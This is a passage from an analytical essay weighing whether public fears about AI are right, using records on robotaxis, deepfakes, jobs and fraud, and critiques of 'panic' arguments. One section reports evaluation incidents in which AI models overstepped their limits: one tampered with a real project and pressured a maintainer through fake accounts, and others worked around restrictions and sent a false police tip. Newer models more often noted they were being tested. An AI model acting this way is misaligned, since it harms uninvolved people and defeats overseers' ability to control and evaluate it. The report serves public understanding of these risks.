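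LEAP's four kinds of expert differed little in their forecasts of AI progress, and the differences were rarely significant. People in the AI industry did not forecast much more progress than economists did. Leaders of the main AI companies were the exception, predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the panel expected it much later.

Company leaders have an obvious reason to exaggerate, since investors pay for the promise of powerful AI. That is a reason to check their forecasts, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem. Mayland thought this statement mattered most for his forecast and had to decide whether Hassabis was serious. The first solution came about 20 months later, from a rival company. One good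 guess doesn't show that Hassabis forecasts reliably, but on this question he came closer than the median of a panel of mostly disinterested experts.

Interests can also bias experts in more than one direction. A company gains from persuading investors that its AI is powerful and from persuading regulators that it is safe. A safety researcher's grants may depend on other people's concern. LEAP received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Effective Altruism. LEAP's prizes for accuracy give participants a reason to be honest about 2026, but nobody can award prizes in time for forecasts about 2100.

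Warnings that go against the speaker's interest deserve more attention. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of gambling with people's lives presumably gave up a salary, so that alarm is harder to attribute to money than a company leader's optimism. But one resignation does not show how many colleagues agree, and an accusation can't be checked for accuracy the way a probability can.

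Expert estimates can also be out of date. MIT's panel answered in late 2025 and LEAP's panel answered the catastrophe questions in May and June 2026, so neither could take account of the Navier–Stokes or Riemann proofs.

### When an expert estimate can show that the public is wrong

Experts are a strong benchmark when they and the public have answered the same question, and when the events they predict happen often enough or soon enough to check the experts' record. Questions about the pace of AI progress come closest to meeting these conditions. Lay forecasters have generally been less accurate than experts, and they expected even less AI progress than experts, who also underestimated it. Critics can fairly say that the public underestimates what AI will soon be able to do, though this is rarely the error they have in mind.

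Agreement between expert groups strengthens a case against the public, but less than it seems to. On the major harm event by 2050, the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70% are much closer to each other than to the public's 35%. But in 2022 both groups also thought gold-level performance at the Olympiad was very unlikely by 2025. Experts who read the same papers can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

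No group has a track record of predicting catastrophes, so expert estimates can at most expose extreme views. If a man gives a 50% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, his estimate is 50 times what LEAP's median expert would give even if AI progress were rapid. He could still be right, but he needs an argument the experts have missed, not just a general distrust of them. If a woman gives the same catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050, her estimate is two and a half times the experts' median, but it is exactly what the median expert would give if AI progress were rapid. She may disagree with the experts only about how fast AI is moving, and so far the people who expected faster progress have been more accurate.

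## Where outcomes can be counted, were the fears right?

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, but many of the fears people report to pollsters concern smaller harms, some of which are already recorded. Regulators log crashes, statisticians count jobs, and the FBI adds up what victims lose to fraud. These records can be used to check five fears, with varying confidence: that driverless cars will hurt people, that fakes will swing elections, that AI will take jobs, that it will help criminals, and that AI systems will act against their instructions. Polls mostly measure worry, but the records can test only the underlying belief about how likely the harm is.

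### Driverless cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. The share who said yes rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023 and was 66% in 2024, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. In AAA's early 2025 survey of 888 people, 61% said yes and another 26% were unsure, InsideEVs reported.

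*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), from the club's research arm, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, has newer figures. In 2025, 80.6% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a fully self-driving car would malfunction, and 68.1% that someone would hack it. But the survey defined such a car as one that drives itself anywhere at any time, which nobody makes yet. Today's robotaxis drive themselves only in certain places and conditions, so their record can't refute these concerns.

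Gallup asked about road safety, which is easier to check. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports an October 2025 poll in which 58% of Americans thought the roads would be safest with all or mostly human drivers, and 19% with all or mostly driverless cars. In 2018 the figures were 47% and 28%, so confidence in driverless cars fell during the years when they began carrying passengers.

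The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
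|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone died or suffered a serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

That is about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and 3 crashes with a death or serious injury, where they would have had about 58.

Waymo sells rides, so it has an interest in these figures, and one of its choices makes its results look better. It raises the human rate to allow for injury crashes that people never report to the police, about 32% of the total by a federal estimate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, and removing it doesn't change the conclusion. Federal rules require the company to report injury crashes, and anyone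 can check its list against the government's. The mileage is the company's own figure, but only a more than fivefold overstatement would erase the difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) leaves out duplicate reports and trivial scrapes, and counts only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

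IIHS also explains that this conclusion cannot be extended to driverless cars in general, because companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. The researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving vehicles from Cruise, a rival, but could not calculate a crash rate without its mileage.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little for useful statistics. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a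 fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). So the malfunctions that the 80.6% worry about do happen. The cars share their software, so a fault in one is usually a fault in all of them. A good average over 271 million miles therefore gives less assurance against a week with many crashes than it would for a million separate human drivers.

### Why deaths take longer to count

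Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a reliable one. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a driverless fleet would be expected to cause 3 deaths in 250 million miles, and by the rule of three used in drug trials, it would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A fleet therefore needs to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death before anyone can be 95% confident that it is less deadly than human drivers. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 300 times the rate of deaths, so the same calculation for injury crashes gives only about 800,000 miles.

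A death in the record raises the requirement.

| Deaths in the fleet's record | Miles needed for 95% confidence of beating human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 250 million |
| 1 | about 395 million |
| 2 | about 525 million |
| 3 | about 645 million |

Waymo's fleet had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and passed 250 million in the spring. Briefly's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* notes that its cars have been in fatal crashes. At the national rate, 271 million miles would bring 3.3 deaths on average, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have one or none about 16% of the time. Even a single death would therefore be too many to show, at the 95% standard, that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

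This isn't evidence that the cars are dangerous. A fleet that killed people a fifth as often as human drivers would average about one death in 395 million miles, and it would pass the test at that distance about three times in four. The national rate is also a rough benchmark. It includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has little or no record, and it counts each death once, whereas a company's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. If two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, the national rate spreads that death over both cars' miles.

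The belief that human drivers are safer is therefore too strong for injuries involving Waymo's cars on city streets. It is undecided for deaths, freeways and other companies' cars. The crash record also doesn't address much of the public's discomfort. In Bishop's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. In a March 2026 poll of 2,081 people, 42% would refuse a robotaxi even if it were completely safe, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. Some of them may not have accepted that it could be completely safe, but others must want something besides safety. Britons were the most uneasy of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, and they fear the loss of jobs most, as Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating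 self-driving cars*.

Familiarity with driverless cars may bring beliefs about them closer to the evidence. Among the 5% of Americans who had ridden in one, Bishop found that 40% would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. But people who already trusted the cars were more likely to ride in one, so the ride can't account for the whole difference.

### Election deepfakes

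A *deepfake* is a realistic recording or image, made with AI, of something that never happened. In April 2024 an Elon University poll found that 78% of American adults thought it likely that AI abuses, such as deepfakes or networks of fake accounts, would affect the outcome of that year's presidential election. They had reason to expect attempts, because in January a political consultant had used a clone of Joe Biden's voice in phone calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters, discouraging them from voting in the primary.

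Researchers who looked for the effect afterwards found little. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI that the magazine Wired had collected from elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive. They judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, by editing a real clip or hiring an impersonator. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around major elections that year. That figure covers only what fact-checkers noticed, and Meta has an interest in reporting a low one.

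None of this rules out an effect from AI. Kamala Harris lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by about 230,000 votes in all, and she would have won the presidency if about 115,000 Trump voters there had chosen her instead. That is about 0.7% of the three states' voters, and no post-election survey can detect an influence that small and trace it to a cause. Concern about AI may also have prevented some of the harm people feared. Regulators, for example, ruled that unsolicited calls using AI voices were illegal within weeks of the New Hampshire incident.

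Still, the 78% thought an effect was likely, not just possible. If it had been likely, there should have been more to find than a few dozen deceptive items worldwide. Their fear was probably too strong as a forecast for 2024.

That verdict can't be assumed to hold for 2026. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in November's midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026). That implies they spent only about $60,000 in 2024, so that election was hardly a test of AI advertising. About 90% of the 2026 ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

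Many AI-made political ads deceived nobody in any important way, because campaigns used AI in place of stock footage. Others were deepfakes, including one that showed a candidate for the Senate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose its use, as Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026).

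Spending shows how hard campaigns tried to reach voters, not how many they persuaded or misled. Measuring that would require, at a minimum, comparing similar voters who did and did not see the ads. The election was only a month ago, so we don't yet know whether the fear was right for 2026.

### Jobs

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that about six in ten adults across 29 countries worried in 2024 that AI would take over many jobs that people now do. AI experts were less pessimistic about jobs than the American public when Pew asked both groups.

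American unemployment, the broadest measure, shows no sign of a collapse in jobs so far. It was 3.6% when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In November 2026 it was 4.0%, although hiring had stalled and employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers ordinarily lay off or discharge each month. Even if none of the 208,000 had found other work, they would add only about 0.12 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

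The count could be too high or too low. It could be too high because a chief executive who has to cut staff after a bad year may attribute the cuts to AI to make the company seem modern. It could be too low because a company that replaces departing workers with software lays nobody off. A graduate who would have got one of those jobs appears in no layoff figure, and if she works in a café instead, she isn't counted as unemployed either. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have if the earlier trend had continued. AI may therefore have added more jobs than companies say it has cut, though new jobs for electricians don't help copywriters who were laid off.

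To find job losses that layoff counts miss, economists compare occupations by *exposure*, meaning how much of the work AI can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This is what one would expect if companies had stopped hiring beginners and kept the people they had.

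Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found nothing comparable in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish paper compared workers whose workplaces had adopted chatbots with those whose workplaces had not, and most people in both groups already had jobs. A decline confined to 22-year-olds looking for their first job would barely show up in its results. American software companies had also hired heavily in 2021 and then faced higher interest rates, which could explain some of the American decline without AI. Both papers predate the systems that can now complete a day's programming unaided.

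The fear is more about the future than the present, and the forecasts cover decades. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts. The median person in every group expected the share of adults in the labour force to decline only slightly, about as much as an ageing population would produce anyway. The public's typical forecast is therefore much less alarming than the 70% suggests, though the two are compatible, since people who expect fewer opportunities may expect only slightly fewer.

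If AI progress turned out to be rapid, the experts expected participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with about half the decline, or 10 million jobs, due to AI. Spread evenly over the period, that would be about 35,000 jobs a month, seven times the rate at which companies now attribute layoffs to AI. The comparison is rough, since a layoff doesn't always mean a lost job, but it suggests that AI layoffs are far below the pace of even that scenario and would have to grow quickly to reach it.

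Someone who believes that AI has already caused mass unemployment is too fearful. It is not yet known whether the 70% are right about the future. The clearest test will be the prediction about half of entry-level office jobs, which can be checked in 2030.

### Crime

When the ONS asked British adults in 2026 how AI might harm their own lives, 63% named a greater chance of cybercrime. The most quoted American measure of cyber-enabled crime, losses reported to the FBI, has risen as they would expect, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

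Those totals cover all internet crime, whether or not AI was involved, and the doubling is much weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The FBI's total was $3.5 billion in 2019, so it nearly tripled in the three years before chatbots became popular and doubled in the three years after. Annual growth slowed from about 43% to about 27%. Had losses kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have reached about $30 billion in 2025. The totals alone give no reason to suspect that criminals acquired a powerful new tool in 2022.

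Concluding that AI has had no effect would be just as wrong. The pandemic moved much of life online after 2019, which could have caused a temporary burst of fraud, and AI may have kept losses rising when they would otherwise have fallen. Asking victims doesn't settle the question, since they may not know that AI was involved. A better test would compare frauds that AI makes much easier, such as impersonating a relative on the phone, with frauds that it hardly affects.

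The experts in LEAP's survey forecast losses under both slow and rapid AI progress, which gives an indirect estimate of how much AI matters.

| Losses reported to the FBI, median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $6 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $15 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $24 billion |

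The experts forecast that losses would grow by $49 billion between 2025 and 2031 under rapid AI progress, and that the faster progress would add $24 billion of that, or about half. AI's full share would be larger, because criminals would also use the AI available in the slow scenario. The experts have only a short record on such questions.

People who investigate cyberattacks have evidence that AI already contributes to them. On 24 November 2026 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The attacks were of familiar kinds but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the agency thought that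 good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Losses therefore need not rise as much as attacks, but many small businesses and households do not follow good security practice.

The 63% were right about the direction of change. Nobody can say whether they were right about its size, because the ONS did not ask them to estimate it and the loss figures do not separate out AI's part. If people are misjudging the risk, they may well be worrying too little, since the public thinks a major AI-driven harm is much less likely than the experts do.

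### AI systems that act against instructions

A third of Americans in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll said autonomous AI agents concerned them more than people using AI to do harm. After two disclosures in October, critics can no longer credibly reply that software does only what people tell it to do.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a test from July. An Anthropic model given a cybersecurity task tampered with a real software project outside the exercise and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person, the model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often answered that attacking would be harmful. In the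 test, the model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, so the results are a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour.

Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. In one case a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called it "unacceptable" that the company took two months to detect and report the incident.

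These episodes therefore caused almost no documented harm, only some wasted time for a software maintainer and a police force, and a loss of trust. Criminals took billions of dollars in the same year, and that contrast supports the view of the 52% of Americans who were more concerned about people misusing AI.

But a run of harmless incidents is weak evidence of how bad the next may be. By the same reasoning as for road deaths, ten harmless incidents are still compatible with a one-in-four chance of serious harm in each. The chance also depends on what the system can reach. A false message to a website that filters spam does no damage, but the same behaviour might do a lot in a system that can move money or change a patient's prescription.

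A rate also needs a denominator, and neither disclosure gives the number of tasks the models performed without trouble. The number of incidents is uncertain too, since one took two months to come to light and the public knows of them mainly because a company and a government institute chose to publish. Later tests may not show whether the problem is shrinking. The institute found that newer Anthropic models attacked less often but more often stated that they were in a test, so some of the improvement may disappear outside testing.

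People who believed that AI systems sometimes act against instructions were right. The belief that this behaviour already does widespread damage is too strong. We don't yet know whether it eventually will, but people who thought the risk was low because they assumed AI systems could not act against instructions should raise their estimates in light of the incidents.

### What the five have in common, and what they leave out

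In all five cases, what people feared does happen. Driverless cars malfunction, campaigns publish deepfakes, companies replace workers, criminals use AI, and AI systems disobey. Worried people and their critics disagree about how often these things happen and how much damage they do, and the evidence so far supports the critics more. The two fears that look too strong, about robotaxi injuries and the 2024 election, are also the two with the most direct evidence. In the unresolved cases, the harm is either small at present or impossible to separate from other causes.

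Both verdicts apply to conditions that may not last. One holds for a single company on city streets, and the other for an election in which campaigns spent almost nothing on AI advertising. Because the technology changes every few months, the same fear can be too strong when people first report it and about right two years later.

The choice of fears also biases the result. Suppose there are ten possible harms, each with a true chance of 20%. People estimate 30% for five of them and 10% for the other five, so their average estimate is right and they overestimate as many harms as they underestimate. If a researcher tracks only the five harms that worry people most, about 20% of them will happen where people expected 30%, and she will report that the public is alarmist. A comparison that starts from a list of popular fears, as this one does, will tend to select the ones that people overestimate.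 A fair test would also start from harms that AI has caused and measure how many people had worried about each of them beforehand.

Governments and insurers keep records of crashes, layoffs and fraud because these were problems long before AI, and the same institutions already have rules, courts and compensation for dealing with them. Other harms that people fear in the polls, including the loss of human connection, the growing difficulty of knowing whether news is real, and extinction, have no such records or remedies. The record on robotaxis provides almost no evidence about any of these, so a critic who has shown that people overrate one danger still has to make the case for each of the others separately.

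## Are dismissals of public fear as panic or ignorance sound?

Critics of public fear about AI usually give one general reason for dismissing it rather than assessing each feared harm. Several did so in September 2026, the month of the resignation from Anthropic and its chief executive's call for a slowdown.

On 14 September, President Donald Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of AI with warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, which is inconsistent with calling the risks a hoax. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that a week later he argued that the warnings came from people who had wrongly predicted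 mass death before. *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2026), published on the conservative website The Patriot Post, attributes the "fearmongering" mostly to a struggle over who controls the industry. Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) compares fear of AI extinction with panic over Covid.

Much of this vocabulary dates from 2023. In May, *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) urged lawmakers to hold off on new AI rules "until the hysteria dissipates". In June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a long essay praising AI that a moral panic is "by its very nature irrational" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

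Some critics are more selective. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but the September debate absurd and irresponsible. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who blindly believe talk of extinction will miss real risks to the economy and society. The experiments with alarming headlines count against the idea that such talk diverts attention, because the headlines left people just as worried about present harms.

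Dismissing public fear of AI as a hoax requires an argument, and critics mostly rely on five: every new technology causes a panic, films and headlines created the fear, somebody profits from it, people use AI anyway, and people do not understand AI.

### Every new technology causes a panic

Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, defines a *technopanic* as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technology, especially when young people use it. An intense response can still be correct, so the label alone does not show that a fear is mistaken. Thierer says such panics depend on *threat inflation*, talk that makes a danger sound much greater than it is. A critic has to show that exaggeration separately for each technology. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic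 and Its Effects*, apply the term to AI and call 2023 and 2024 "banner years" for technopanics.

Suppose that one new technology in ten does serious damage and that all ten cause a panic. Panic over the latest one is then no evidence that it is dangerous or safe, and the chance of serious damage is still one in ten. Someone who raises their estimate to 50% only because other people are alarmed is too afraid, and a critic can rightly object that people always panic. But a critic who lowers the estimate to zero for that reason makes the same mistake in the other direction.

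In *Why AI will save the world* (2023), published by his investment firm a16z, Andreessen gives electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples of technologies that people feared. He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes. Cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year by the 1970s, so people who had feared they would be deadly were right, even though most people decided that cars were worth having.

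*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) gives the fullest account of how these worries recur. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared them to alcoholics. Researchers later asked nearly the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media. In Orben's account, the public becomes worried and politicians hand the problem to scientists. The scientists have no theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again, and the public moves on to worrying about a newer technology before they have an answer.

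By Orben's account, people stopped worrying about each of these technologies because they moved on to the next, not because evidence calmed them, so critics can't use this cycle to show that the old fears were wrong. Nobody now fears radio drama, mostly because children stopped listening to it. Some evidence did count against the fears, such as a 1961 study that found television did not make children more aggressive.

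Comparisons with past fears also have to involve the same kind of harm. Past fears about radio and comics are a reasonable guide to the worry that chatbots will damage children's character. For jobs, Wladawsky-Berger suggests a better precedent, the shift of workers out of farming in the early 20th century and out of manufacturing in recent decades. Many workers who feared losing their livelihoods in those years did lose them, though new kinds of work appeared for others. Neither precedent helps much in judging fears about voice-cloning fraud or a system that breaks its instructions.

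History is least useful for judging the risk of extinction. In a passage reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project, Grady and Castro claim that "the tech apocalypse never arrives". But any society able to publish that claim must have survived so far, even if only by luck. Even ignoring this problem, a record of 20 powerful technologies that did not end civilisation would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to about one in seven from the next.

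Trump's argument about earlier predictions is better in one way, because it concerns the record of particular forecasters. It would work against anyone who had confidently predicted disaster by a date that has since passed, but not against most published estimates, such as the 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 from LEAP's median expert, because their deadlines are decades away.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

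Critics of regulation have compiled lists of fears that they say came to nothing. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency book, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 such cases and checked each against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a confirmed false alarm only if regulators had acted on the fear and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that there was no danger.

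| Verdict of the review | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that never led to regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

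The 28 real risks include global warming, the subject that Trump chose for his comparison.

The figure of four is too low for judging public fear because it leaves out false fears that regulators resisted. In 1998, for example, a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, an assumption that favors the critics, there would be 15 false fears and 28 real ones.

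The count of 28 real risks may be too high. The review first appeared as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In a reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that it labelled uncertain risks as real on weak grounds, such as by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. The list does include some surprises, such as the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, which American food regulators consider safe. If Cox were right about half of the 28, there would be 14 real fears and 15 false ones.

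Even that would be a poor result for the critics, since they chose the cases. The list leaves out fears that nobody disputes any longer, such as the fear of smoking, and including them would raise the share of real risks. It also leaves out false alarms too minor for anyone to remember, which would lower the share if they were counted. Most of the cases concern chemicals, drugs and food, so the ratio can't serve as an estimate for AI.

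A calibrated fear can also lead to a false alarm. In January 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at an American army base, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. The epidemic never came, and some vaccinated people developed a rare nerve disease.

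The previous pandemic, in 1968, had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. By the expected-loss rule, spending $135 million to prevent a loss of that size is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above about 3.5%, or about 7% if vaccination would prevent only half of it. These figures leave out the vaccine's harm, which officials did not foresee. An expert who put the chance of a pandemic at 20% could have been calibrated and right to support the programme, even though no pandemic came. Hansen and Tickner still fault the officials for leaving dissenting scientists out of the discussion.

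### Films and headlines

Andreessen (2023) assured his readers that AI is not a killer robot "like you see in the movies", and Trump mocked the idea of robots marching into cities. Both imply that people took their fears from fiction. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) make a more careful, scholarly version of this argument in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describing how a fear can grow because people keep hearing it. Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls this the most important idea he has come across in 20 years.

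In an *availability cascade*, people who know little about a danger reasonably take other people's alarm as information, while people who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. As people hear the fear expressed more often, examples come to mind more easily and the danger seems more likely. Activists, companies or officials can start a cascade deliberately.

A simple model shows how much evidence this kind of agreement provides. Suppose a chemical is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each person in a town has one private clue that points to the truth 70% of the time. People state their opinions in turn, each hearing the earlier ones. If the first two both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own clue points to "safe", because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same. The first two will both say "dangerous" 49% of the time if the chemical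 is dangerous and 9% of the time if it is safe, so their agreement multiplies the odds of danger by about 5.4, and the opinions that follow add nothing. A poll finding that nearly everyone in the town is afraid is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, but it is still some evidence, and nobody has reasoned badly.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example of a harmful cascade is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. After the canal overflowed in 1976, newspapers reported residents' fears, and Lois Gibbs, a local mother, organised a campaign that reached national television. Studies reporting high rates of illness and damaged chromosomes made the news, and people who questioned the findings risked fierce criticism. The government moved hundreds of families, and Congress created a $1.6 billion programme to clean up waste sites.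 Later reviews discredited the studies, and Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved the site posed a significant risk.

Hansen and Tickner, however, list Love Canal among the 28 real risks. The two reviews disagree partly because Hansen and Tickner counted a risk as real if people were exposed to a hazard, while Kuran and Sunstein looked for proof of significant risk to the residents. Two careful reviews can therefore disagree about whether the best-known case of mass alarm was a mistake, even decades later and with thousands of soil, air and water samples to examine.

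Cascades can also spread true beliefs. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the campaign against smoking and the struggle for black civil rights, and they say such campaigns often benefit society by drawing attention to neglected problems. If a fear spread through a cascade, that removes some of the support for it, but the fear may still be correct.

The cascade account fits American fear of AI only in part. A cascade depends partly on doubters keeping quiet, and in September 2026 the president was the loudest doubter. Films are an even weaker explanation for the recent rise in pessimism. They had shown killer robots for decades, so they can't explain why the share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points in the eleven months after April 2025. Films might still explain why some people picture robots when a pollster mentions extinction.

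To justify dismissing a fear as panic or ignorance, a critic would have to trace it to a specific false report and show that the fear persisted after the correction. The vaccine scare nearly meets that standard.

### Who profits from the fear?

Andreessen divides the people who warn about AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". SiliconANGLE (2023), a technology news site, describes the first as sincere believers in the panic and the second as people who take advantage of it. The labels come from the economist Bruce Yandle's account of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they faced less competition on that day. In the AI version, the bootleggers are large companies that support strict rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Other critics accuse the companies of talking about doom because it makes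 their products sound powerful.

Either charge may be true of some speakers. But bootleggers profit from a ban on Sunday drinking whether or not the drinking does any harm. Likewise, if a company would issue a warning regardless of whether the danger existed, the warning is no evidence either way, and it makes sense to ignore it and look at the other evidence.

A good deal of the evidence for some fears comes from sources that neither sell AI nor need it to sound dangerous. A government institute ran the July test in which an AI model attacked a real software project. Economists used payroll records to find the fall in young workers' employment, and the FBI collects its fraud figures from victims. LEAP's superforecasters also thought a major AI-driven harm by 2050 was likely.

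Fear of extinction from AI has less independent expert support, because many of the people who have thought about it longest work for AI companies or for organisations that exist to prevent it, and there are no outcomes to check their predictions against. Dismissing someone's fear is reasonable if she holds it only because the head of an AI company predicted extinction, but if she was persuaded by an argument that she can examine for herself, it doesn't matter who profits from it.

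Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, so company propaganda is also unlikely to persuade the public. But people sometimes believe a speaker they distrust when he seems to be confessing, which may be why warnings from inside the industry get attention.

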